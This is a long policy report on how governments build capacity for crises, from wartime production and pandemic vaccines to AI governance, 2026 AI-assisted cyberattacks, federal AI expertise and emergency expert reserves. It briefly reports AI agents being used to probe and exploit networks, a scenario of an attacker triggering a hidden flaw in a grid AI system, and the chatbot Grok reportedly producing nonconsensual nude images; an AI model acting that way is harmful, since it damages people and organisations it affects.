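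Britain and Germany make a closer comparison. In 1941, each devoted about 55% of national income to the war. Britain had the smaller economy and had rearmed much less, yet produced slightly more munitions. Harrison's 1988 article contrasts Britain's committees, which set priorities centrally, with Germany's rival authorities, which each controlled part of the economy and resisted coordination.

But the gap also arose because Germany had chosen a large army and expected short campaigns. In 1941 Britain spent 3.4 times as much on munitions as on military pay, while Germany's ratio was only 0.8. When the war became long, Germany's munitions output doubled between 1942 and 1944 while Britain's levelled off, even though authority in Germany remained divided. Better administration probably helped Britain, but these figures can't show by how much.

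Scherner and Streb (2017) examined annual audits of six firms and found no sudden jump in German aircraft production, although popular accounts credit the German increase to Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in 1942. The government had moved to fixed-price contracts in 1937 and told firms in 1938 to concentrate on a few types of aircraft, and output then grew steadily as factories expanded and workers gained experience. Harrison gives a similar account of Lord Beaverbrook, Britain's minister of aircraft production in 1940, who benefited from programmes and factories that his predecessors had started. Both men took over as earlier investments were beginning to raise output. Ilzetzki's data show the same kind of lag, with new floor space coming into use about nine months after the spending on it.

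### Two recent tests

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, used wartime methods on a single product. Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. From May 2020, while trials were still running, the government paid companies to build production lines and make doses, and signed contracts to buy them. Pfizer's first contract, signed in July, was worth $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

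The programme backed six candidates that used three different technologies. If each candidate had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Candidates based on the same technology may fail together, so it helped to use three technologies.

Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, about seven months after the programme began. The programme was only part of the reason for this speed. Scientists had already studied related coronaviruses and mRNA vaccines for years, and Pfizer took no federal money for development. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then. The government had prepared its contracts with companies much better than it had prepared state and local health departments to give the injections.

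Ukraine's drone purchases since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 are a harder test, because Ukraine is much poorer and its factories are under attack. Its defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024, almost all from Ukrainian makers, and in March 2025 announced plans to buy about 4.5 million that year. The government had cut import taxes on parts and allowed makers a profit of up to 25%, which drew in hundreds of small firms. It later let military units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment of their choice, which tied orders to results at the front.

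Small drones suit this approach because workshops can assemble them from cheap commercial parts, many of them Chinese. Ukraine could not have expanded fighter jet production in the same way. Money also limited output, and officials said factories could make more drones than the state could afford. Many small, fast purchases are hard to audit, but in August 2025, during the war, Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies said they had uncovered a scheme to inflate drone contracts by up to 30%.

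### What could anyone have measured beforehand?

A military readiness index in 1939 would have ranked the United States near the bottom of the major powers. It would have counted soldiers and weapons, which were a poor guide to what an economy could later produce. Prewar income would have been a much better guide, but no government can transform its country's income within a few years.

Spare capacity is easier to change. Inspectors can count idle floor space, unused shifts and unemployed workers, and a government that pays for reserve factories can't easily fake them. The count should include parts and materials, because the scarcest input limits output. Inspectors should also record how long new capacity takes to come into use, since a factory that needs nine months of work is little help in a war that may be lost in six.

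Governments can test their production statistics with a drill that asks officials how much of a critical material the country has, who is using it and how much more they could use. The United States would have passed only part of this test. It could estimate national income well, but as late as January 1943 an article from the U.S. Naval Institute said that nobody had found a way to collect data on how much material war producers needed. Many governments now lack the specialists to make comparable estimates for AI.

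A law that grants contracting powers, like one that grants emergency banking powers, doesn't show how officials will use them. Nelson's Board had broad authority over production in January 1942 but soon handed much of it to the military. Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, joined the Board that September to manage production and spent his first months fighting to get that authority back.

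Trained administrators are harder to count, because many of the people who ran the war economy came from business and a 1939 census of officials would have missed them. A better indicator would be how quickly an agency can hire outsiders and give them real work. The Board also trained officers and businessmen in special schools before the Controlled Materials Plan took effect.

Public consent may be the hardest to measure in advance, since one attack can change it overnight. Americans accepted rationing and wage controls, but household consumption rose during the war, and the government never had to order civilians into particular jobs, as other Allied governments did. Their experience therefore can't show how they would have responded to compulsory job assignments or a steep fall in living standards.

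Much of this evidence comes from countries that won. Ilzetzki studied only American plants, and nobody has comparable data on whether pressure made factories more productive in Japan or Italy. Harrison, whose comparison includes the losers, gives administration the least credit. War also supplies a goal that most people share, and officials can measure progress by counting aircraft or tanks. Even with that advantage, the army and navy spent much of 1942 competing for steel.

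## Do lessons from past shocks carry over to AI?

American officials in 1942 argued over how to allocate steel, but nearly all of them wanted to win the war, and they could measure progress by counting the bombers leaving the factories. Governments facing rapid AI progress don't share a goal, since some want to lead in the technology and others want to slow it down, and no official statistic measures how well a country is coping. The table compares four kinds of shock. Its war column describes the United States in the Second World War, and its AI column is partly a forecast.

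| | Pandemic | Banking crisis | War | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Weeks | Days for a bank run, years for bad loans | About 18 months of rearmament before Pearl Harbor | Years for the general trend, perhaps weeks for a particular danger |
| Duration | About three years | Days for a run, years for the recovery | Nearly four years | No clear end |
| Agreement on the goal | Broad at first, then disputed | Broad on stopping the panic, weak on who pays | Very broad | Weak |
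| Visible measure of success | Deaths, though many countries undercount them | Withdrawals, bank lending | Aircraft and tanks delivered | None that governments agree on |
| Who holds the knowledge | Mostly public and university scientists | Banks, but examiners can demand their records | Manufacturers, with the state as their customer | Mostly AI companies |
| Can mistakes be reversed? | Rules can, deaths can't | Often, at a cost | Partly, but lost months can't | Sometimes; nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
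| Does the threat keep changing? | Yes, through new variants | Somewhat, as cash shortages become insolvency | Yes, as the enemy adapts | Yes, with each new model |

The length of the shock affects how useful every trait is. Surge capacity suits an emergency that ends, because an agency that borrows 200 experts for six months must then give them back. If new AI models keep arriving, the agency needs permanent staff.

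The case for state technical capacity is stronger for AI than for past shocks. The examiners who ran the American bank stress tests could see the banks' records and knew the business they were checking. AI changes every few months, and the companies control access to it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) of the British think tank Chatham House, notes that most regulators rely on what developers report or voluntarily let them test.

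The lesson about decision speed carries over only in part. Legislators can still approve emergency powers in advance, as they did for banks. But officials facing a bank run know that guaranteeing deposits usually stops it, and few remedies for an AI emergency have that kind of record. Acting fast carries little risk if a government can undo the decision, for example by suspending a model that runs on its developer's computers. Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, a quick order to withdraw it achieves little.

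Information integrity matters more for AI than it did in the pandemic, and is harder to check. Researchers could correct poor COVID-19 death counts by using estimates of excess mortality, because many countries register almost every death. No comparable register exists for harm from AI.

The evidence on trust is weaker for AI. Trust plausibly reduced infections because millions of people had to change their behaviour. It could also help if the public had to install urgent updates or ignore messages falsely claiming to come from officials. It would help much less if the response depended on a dozen companies halting a product.

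Societies need coordination capacity more for AI than they did in past shocks, but it will be harder to achieve. The central banks that prepared swap lines all gained from them, and the wartime Allies had a common enemy. The United States and China, whose cooperation matters most for AI, are each other's main rivals.

### What older crises add

Three kinds of past shock are a small sample. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) analyse a larger one of 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial era. They find that consequences such as war and epidemics varied widely, were uncorrelated with one another and were largely unpredictable, and they conclude that there is no typical crisis.

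Jehn (2024) summarises an earlier version of the study in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* and explains that the team defined a crisis as a period of high stress and risk of breakdown, which includes societies that came close to disaster but avoided it. The team found 250 cases through historians' suggestions and dropped those with too little reliable data. The remaining 168 run from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century and include the French Revolution and Japan's Meiji Restoration.

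The team then gave each crisis a severity score by adding up signs of turmoil, such as population loss, assassinated rulers, elites who lost their positions and state break-up. In a separate score, they counted later reforms that improved people's well-being or freedom, such as wider voting rights or large public programmes.

The median crisis lasted 22 years, with a range from less than one year to more than 200. About half included some kind of civil war, and about 5% ended in collapse. Most led to no reform, and severe crises brought no more reform than mild ones. Reform followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution and 23% of the others. States with more complex administrations reformed less.

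The result for revolutions follows partly from how the team defines them. The team counts an uprising as a revolution only if it aims to create new political institutions, so a successful revolution will often bring reform.

The result for administration concerns how much states reformed, not how well they survived, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the case for state capacity. States with more levels of hierarchy reformed more, as long as the extra levels weren't mainly administrative. Jehn suggests that highly specialised bureaucracies make new policies harder to introduce. But the different kinds of hierarchy tend to grow together, so their effects are hard to separate. The finding is best read as a warning that adding offices doesn't necessarily make it easier for a government to change.

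The Black Death makes a closer comparison because the same disease struck different societies. According to Jehn, it led to some redistribution of wealth and stronger rights for workers in England, but mainly to repression in Egypt. The outcomes differed largely because of how elites responded, which is harder to measure beforehand than the number of officials or laws.

These crises are an imperfect guide to AI, mainly because they were slow. A state can replace most of its leaders and train a new generation of officials over 22 years, but not during a fast shock. The data also end before most governments had national income accounts or regulators for advanced technology.

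As with banking crises, averted societal crises are easy to miss because they leave little mark on history, as an article on the website Resilience points out. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, a brief by members of the same project for the research network SUERF, reports that the vast majority of the crises ended in mass death, failed institutions, civil war or collapse. The findings may be this bleak partly because averted crises were missed.

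Hoyer and others have also studied four societies that reformed in time. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, lists them as early Republican Rome, England during the Chartist movement for voting rights, Russia in the mid-nineteenth century and the United States in the Progressive Era. These cases show that a state can reform under pressure without breaking down first. But a study of four successes can't show whether other societies tried the same reforms and failed. Russia also avoided revolution only until 1905.

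### Does global AI governance need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. The United States and China put national advantage first, international bodies can't enforce rules, and governments disagree about basic facts. A crisis could change that by shortening the time for decisions, weakening vetoes and making inaction a worse option than cooperation. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, for example, states agreed to safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

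This is compatible with Hoyer and colleagues' finding that worse crises did not bring more reform. If one crisis in ten produced a treaty and calm periods never did, a crisis would be necessary for a treaty but would usually fail to produce one. Their database is made up of crises, so it can't show how often states reform in calm periods, and it covers reforms within societies rather than agreements between them. It is useful here as a check on famous examples, because people remember Chernobyl partly for the rules that followed it.

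Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises guarantee neither progress nor good practice. They argue that a crisis opens a brief opportunity, and that what governments do with it depends on whether people see the event as a shared threat, whether anyone has the accepted authority to act, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main players' interests align.

The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions fairly well. All the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the panic spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had powers and staff. Extensive new rules followed, though poorer countries had little influence over them. An AI disaster might meet the conditions less well. If it hurt only one of the two great powers, the other would have less reason to accept limits, and the two might not agree on the cause.

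WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, shows that little can follow from a crisis without such preparation. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the attack led to very little change internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan for responding. It did help governments make clear that hospitals are off limits, but United Nations experts had developed the relevant norms by 2015, so the crisis strengthened existing rules more than it created new ones.

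The Chatham House paper recommends drafting treaties now and giving AI safety institutes emergency powers with agreed triggers and democratic oversight. Waiting for a disaster before taking these steps is a poor plan if the disaster might be irreversible. Outsiders can check before a shock whether the draft treaties and the powers exist, as they can with emergency banking powers.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

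The recent rise in AI-assisted hacking offers an early, limited test of these ideas. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, as quoted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). When that article appeared on 3 November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of software flaws that companies were finding.

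Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that security testers had designed for their own work. Its AI agents search a network for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The agents are fast, thorough and cheap to run, but they are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now.

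The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. So the main failure came after the warning, when many organisations did not follow long-standing expert advice. WannaCry had exposed the same problem nine years earlier. A skilled central agency can detect and assess a threat, but it can't install updates on other organisations' computers.

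Japan has published better numbers. Its Personal Information Protection Commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October. These figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

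The reports show a real problem, but they don't measure the number of attacks, because one breach at a shared supplier can affect hundreds of customers, each of which may file a report. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes an intrusion at one company, Arcadia, that affected nearly 800 organisations. The share of breaches involving AI is also uncertain, because *Double Trouble* reports only that many are thought to have involved it.

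Japan's politicians recognised the danger before they agreed on a response. On 9 October, the head of the ruling party's cybersecurity body called the attacks a "national cyberspace emergency". The government promised emergency measures on 30 October and had announced them by 6 November, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks*. Taking four weeks to announce measures is quick for a government but slow compared with software that can find a forgotten password in minutes.

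It is too early to judge the measures. A private survey, which counts breaches differently from the Commission, found 237 in November. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that 52 of these came through outside providers of services such as email distribution, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer.

South Korea also suffered a wave of attacks. An expert whom Sim and Teo interviewed points to the two countries' highly digital economies and many wealthy companies. *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, from the website News On Japan, attributes the attacks on Japan to AI removing the language barrier that used to deter foreign hackers. If that is right, AI made Japan more vulnerable without any change in its institutions, and a readiness score from a few years ago would not have reflected this.

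Nobody can yet say whether Japan fared worse than Britain. Japan requires companies to report breaches within three to five days and has published the totals, while the NCSC's assessment gave no comparable count. Strict reporting can make a country look worse, as it did with COVID-19 deaths.

For the same reason, there is no good evidence that any earlier cyber-readiness score predicted the attacks. The International Telecommunication Union's 2024 index put Britain, Japan and South Korea in its top tier, so that grade could not have distinguished between them. A fair test would need breach counts collected the same way in many countries and adjusted for how much each relies on digital services.

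The methods may also change before anyone runs that test. In a further warning in December 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC told all organisations that progress in frontier models has changed their risks. An index that rewards defences against the autumn's attacks could soon be out of date.

Dependence on shared suppliers may be a more durable indicator, because it matters whatever method the attacker uses. At least 111 Japanese municipalities relied on Arcadia for disaster alerts. After the intrusion, the responsible minister told local governments to arrange more than one way to send them. Before any attack, officials could have counted how many municipalities had only one.

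## How much technical expertise do governments have?

To find out what a new AI model can do, a government needs people who have tested such models before, computers to run the model on, and access to the model itself. Governments use this technical capacity to evaluate models, buy and run AI systems, advise decision-makers, and bring in more experts in an emergency. A government can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, so each needs its own indicator.

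| Job | Indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Specialists in post who have tested an advanced model before its release | It leaves out how much time and computing power they had |
| Buying and running systems | Share of AI contracts that officials can assess without the vendor's help | Agencies may flatter themselves, so an auditor should check a sample |
| Advising decision-makers | Days from a test result to written advice reaching whoever must decide | Fast advice can be wrong, or the recipient can ignore it |
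| Adding experts in an emergency | Days from a request to an outside expert starting work, timed in an unannounced drill | Calling up five people is easier than calling up 200 |

The American government would struggle to fill in the first and last rows for itself. In late 2025, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a plan for emergency hiring. Interviews for the plan indicated that the government has no full list of its AI security specialists with security clearances, and that agencies often don't know what skills other agencies have.

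### Who can test a new model?

Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. It opened in November 2023 and grew out of a task force that started with £100 million. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, and with recruiting skilled people into government for less than companies would pay them. That number of vulnerabilities is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many the institute missed.

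The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on the goodwill of companies and of the US government. In October 2026, the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to *Telegraph* reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). A lasting block would have removed much of the institute's value without changing the number of specialists it employs.

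The AI Security Institute's own research gives a rough idea of how long such a block would delay testers. The institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and test open-weight models, so testers who lost access to closed ones could still track AI's hacking ability, but with roughly that delay. For most of 2025, the delay would have been six to ten months. Even the shorter delay is too long if a dangerous ability spreads within weeks.

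The American equivalent is part of NIST, the agency that runs the flaw database. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had slightly more than 20 staff in late 2025, according to LawAI. The president's budget request for 2027 would raise its funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million (NIST, 2026) but cut NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. The think tank IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little for its duties. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A House committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security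 center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Developers also choose whether to give the centre access to unreleased models. The White House finished a framework for testing these models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Like its British counterpart, the centre can examine open-weight models without permission, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2 among the centre's work.

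Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. France launched its institute in early 2025 by linking existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and its national computer science institute, rather than creating a new legal entity. This assembles experts quickly, but they still have their old jobs. France also belongs to the European Union, whose AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. Britain has a specialised team of testers but no power to demand such access.

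### Does the advice reach the people who decide?

Test results help a government only if someone who understands them can explain them to a minister in time. Britain has a short route from experts to ministers. Jade Leung is both vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day.

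The American route is also short but less formal. Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which describes concerns about the centre's independence. Another version of the same story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) had already cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing.

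Reporting to the White House could bring technical advice closer to the president, but it could also make unwelcome results harder to deliver. The economists who challenged American war production plans in 1942 had no programme of their own to defend, whereas the AI centre's duties, according to NIST, include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its staff may therefore have to judge the risks of products whose foreign sales they are meant to protect.

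### Can agencies judge what they buy?

Most officials who need AI expertise run benefit offices, hospitals and border checks. They need to know whether the system a vendor is selling them works, but they will never test an unreleased model.

The best data on government use of AI come from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which combines the American government's lists of its AI uses with job listings and interviews. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times as many as in 2023. Five large agencies accounted for more than half, while the 11 small agencies that reported had only 60 in total. These counts are rough because agencies report on themselves, some list ordinary statistical software as AI, and the Defense Department doesn't have to report. Clearer reporting rules probably explain part of the growth.

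Hiring has been much more modest. Since 2016, the government has posted more than 56,000 technical job listings, of which just over 1,600, or slightly less than 3%, mentioned AI skills. That share rose from zero to about 8% in 2024, so the average understates recent demand. Listings also don't show how many people with AI skills the government hired, because one listing may fill several posts or none, and a good data scientist may have joined through a listing that never mentioned AI.

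The decline since 2024 is more worrying than the average. Agencies posted 318 AI listings in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026. The two counts may differ slightly in what they include, but agencies were advertising for fewer people who could oversee AI systems while quickly adding more of those systems.

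Outside companies supply much of the expertise that agencies lack. Among AI uses for which agencies described the developer, contractors helped develop 72% of those in full operation but only about half of those still in preparation. Brookings suggests that newer projects may rely more on in-house staff because agencies have become more capable, or that agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a vendor to make it work at scale. A single year's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

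An agency can safely rely on contractors only if someone on its staff can check their work. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation, those that are the main basis for important decisions, lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing their risks. These gaps may reflect poor paperwork as well as poor oversight, but either would make an official's job harder when a system fails.

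The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases and conducted interviews at five agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). All five said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials buying a system to help decide benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors. The federal cybersecurity agency said a lack of data scientists and security experts had caused delays.

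Some purchasing mistakes limited what an agency could do later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool that assesses disaster damage but failed to obtain certain data rights, so it couldn't share the results with state governments and other federal agencies. In another purchase, FEMA used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then couldn't require the vendor to test the system after delivery, which left the agency less able to find out whether it worked.

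Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take so long to award, up to two years, that what the agency buys is no longer innovative. GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they can't show how common each problem is across the government. GAO also found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined systematically collected lessons from those purchases. All four agreed to start. Collecting lessons is an inexpensive way to build adaptive capacity, since an agency with few experts can at least avoid repeating another agency's mistake.

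### Did DOGE reduce technical capacity?

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Donald Trump created in January 2025, promised to modernise federal technology and cut waste. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE removed many of the people who were already modernising that technology.

The Biden administration began a hiring drive for AI specialists in October 2023, and about a quarter of all federal AI job listings since 2016 date from 2024 or later. Many of the people who filled those jobs were still on probation when mass dismissals began in February 2025, so they were easy to fire. The federal workforce as a whole shrank by about 250,000. DOGE also took over the White House's technology team, and the government closed 18F, a small agency that built digital services. Brookings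 adds that employees who heard AI described as a way to cut jobs had good reason to resist it.

DOGE's defenders hold that the old system was failing and that agencies could do more with fewer people and better tools. Brookings agrees that DOGE identified real problems, including convoluted rules, difficulty hiring, and data that agencies couldn't share with one another. It also grants that DOGE showed agencies could share data much faster, although courts found that DOGE staff had accessed private records without a legitimate need. The later Brookings study quotes a DOGE official who wanted more specialists: "There's not enough tech talent here." The administration has since launched the U.S. Tech Force, which brings in technologists for two years. Defenders can also point out that reported uses of AI rose by 69% in 2025, after the cuts.

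That rise shows that agencies adopted more AI, but not that they could judge it well. The evidence against DOGE is also incomplete, because nobody has published a count of the AI specialists who left. Brookings says it is unclear how much of the newly hired talent the government lost. LawAI reports that the Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and that a number of them have since resigned or accepted an offer to leave. DOGE probably reduced technical capacity, but the size of the loss is unknown. A yearly count of specialists in post would have shown how large it was.

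### How would a reserve of experts work?

No government is likely to employ enough specialists for every AI emergency. Hiring hundreds of them at market salaries would be very expensive, and experts who leave industry can fall behind as the technology changes. LawAI therefore proposes a reserve corps of outside experts whom the American government could call up within days. LawAI examined the existing ways to bring in outsiders quickly and found a serious limit in each.

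| Existing route | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Excludes employees of for-profit companies |
| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Can't do work that regular employees already do |
| Appointment under Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules | Offers no way to share salary costs with the home employer |
| Contract with the expert's employer | New contracts take months, and contractors can't make the government's decisions |

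The three hiring routes usually take three to six months, even though they skip the normal competition for posts. A Secret security clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often more than a year.

With the reserve, this waiting would happen before the emergency. Congress would pass a law creating a programme office, or the government's personnel office would create a new Schedule A authority. The office would then recruit people from companies, universities, non-profit groups and federally funded research centres. It would get them cleared in advance and train them, perhaps twice a year, alongside the agencies they might have to help.

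In one of LawAI's scenarios, an attacker triggers a hidden flaw in an AI system that helps run the power grid. The office would call up people with the right skills, who would leave their usual jobs for days or weeks to find the flaw, check whether other systems contain it, and design a safe way for humans to take over. They would serve as special government employees, a legal category for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year.

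The "special government employee" category also eases the problem of pay. Federal salaries reach six figures at most, while the best-paid researchers at leading AI companies earn seven or eight. A regular federal employee generally can't accept outside pay for government work, but a special government employee can keep drawing a company salary.

Other barriers would remain. Only citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many of the AI researchers working in the United States. Agencies differ in how strictly they treat past drug use, which could disqualify or deter some candidates. Several researchers at leading AI companies told LawAI that they would be less willing to join a programme run by Homeland Security. NIST's centre would be a more natural host, but it is small and has little experience of emergencies.

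The reserve is still a proposal, and the best evidence for it comes from other fields. FEMA, for example, signs contracts for supplies and services before disasters and activates them afterwards. Advance contracts for AI experts could work similarly. LawAI's interviewees estimated that an agency could place an order under an existing contract within weeks, or two months at most.

In a long emergency, reservists would approach their 130-day limit, and their employers would want them back. Permanent staff would still have to decide whom to call, explain the agency's systems to them and judge their advice. LawAI acknowledges that building permanent capacity is important, and federal rules require agencies to have enough in-house expertise to evaluate what contractors tell them.

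### The conflict of interest

The people who know an advanced model best usually work for the company that built it, and often own shares in the company. If the model caused a disaster, the government would need their help to understand what went wrong, but their advice could determine whether their employer faced blame, a recall or a ban.

American criminal law bars federal employees from substantial involvement in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or their employer's. This rule applies fully to special government employees, although some other ethics rules are looser for them. So if the failed grid system ran on a model from company A, reservists from company A might need a waiver to work on the case. Reservists from a rival company might have an incentive to blame the model, and company A would be reluctant to show them its secrets.

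Hiring the same people as contractors avoids most of the personal conflict-of-interest rules, but they would still have an incentive to protect their employers. LawAI suggests waivers for particular cases and barriers that keep reservists away from certain information and decisions. Agencies would have to prepare these before an emergency because each takes an ethics lawyer time to arrange.

A reserve of 200 people drawn mostly from four AI companies might also supply far fewer than that in an emergency that affected all four. The company whose model had failed would need its best engineers for its own response, and the other developers would be checking whether their models had the same flaw.

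Governments also depend on companies outside emergencies. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the United States, the company Scale AI worked in partnership with NIST's centre to build a test meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models, according to *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026). These arrangements give governments resources and skills they would otherwise lack. But if the British laboratory assesses its supporters' models, its staff will have a reason to keep those companies content, as does any evaluator that relies on companies to grant access voluntarily.

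A government can reduce conflicts of interest by recruiting first from organisations with less at stake. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE already have many staff with security clearances, and non-profit groups such as METR have tested advanced models. LawAI doubts that either source is large enough alone. Before an emergency, the reserve's managers could count, for each major developer, the specialists able to investigate its models without a waiver. If they found none for a company, the government would have to rely on that company to investigate itself.

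## How fast should governments decide?

Testers who discover that a new AI model can attack a power grid usually have no authority to stop its release. Someone with that authority has to decide what to do, and companies or agencies then have to do it. A government can measure separately how long discovery, decision and action take, and add them to get the total response time.

| Delay | From | To | How to time it in an exercise |
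|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The earliest sign of the problem | A warning that reaches someone who can act | Hide one serious report among a week of routine ones |
| Decision | That warning | A binding order | Stop the clock only when an official signs a legally valid order |
| Implementation | The order | Its effect | Have a company suspend a test copy of a model |

Incident logs, minutes and signed orders give dates for all three, but detection is hard to time fairly. After a disaster, investigators can easily find the email that gave the warning because they know what happened next, but the official who received it may have had 200 other emails that day. Timing implementation requires a rule for when it counts as finished, such as when 95% of organisations have complied, because the last few may take months.

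### Timing two AI decisions

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Its most demanding rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing these rules in November 2025, when the technical standards that companies needed were still unfinished. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

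The United States recently acted much faster. On 29 September 2026, the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump announced a task force on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and it had adopted its charter by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). By early December, the task force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

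| | EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | American deadline for external auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Executive order, 29 September 2026 |
| Decision | June 2024 | By early December 2026 |
| Planned effect | 2 December 2027 | 31 December 2026 |
| Total | 6 years and 7 months | 3 months |

Both counts start with a formal act, so neither total includes the time taken to notice the problem. The EU's decision also carries more weight, because its rules bind thousands of companies by law. The White House prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and a later president could easily drop its demands. The European total also describes one of the slowest parts of the AI Act. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025.

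EU legislators can move faster when they are already negotiating a suitable law. Early in 2026, the chatbot Grok reportedly created millions of nude images of real people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps*). Negotiators added a ban on such tools to the law that postponed the high-risk rules, with the ban applying from 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal.

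### What does a delay cost?

If a capability doubles every *d* months, then during a delay of *L* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives one estimate of *d*. It tested 20 AI models on eight AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The paper measured a model's efficiency by comparing the computing time it needed to reach a given score with the computing time the best human expert on that problem needed. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

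The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from three members of Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary halt dangerous models almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If research efficiency doubled every three months, it would rise 2^(18/3) = 64-fold in that time.

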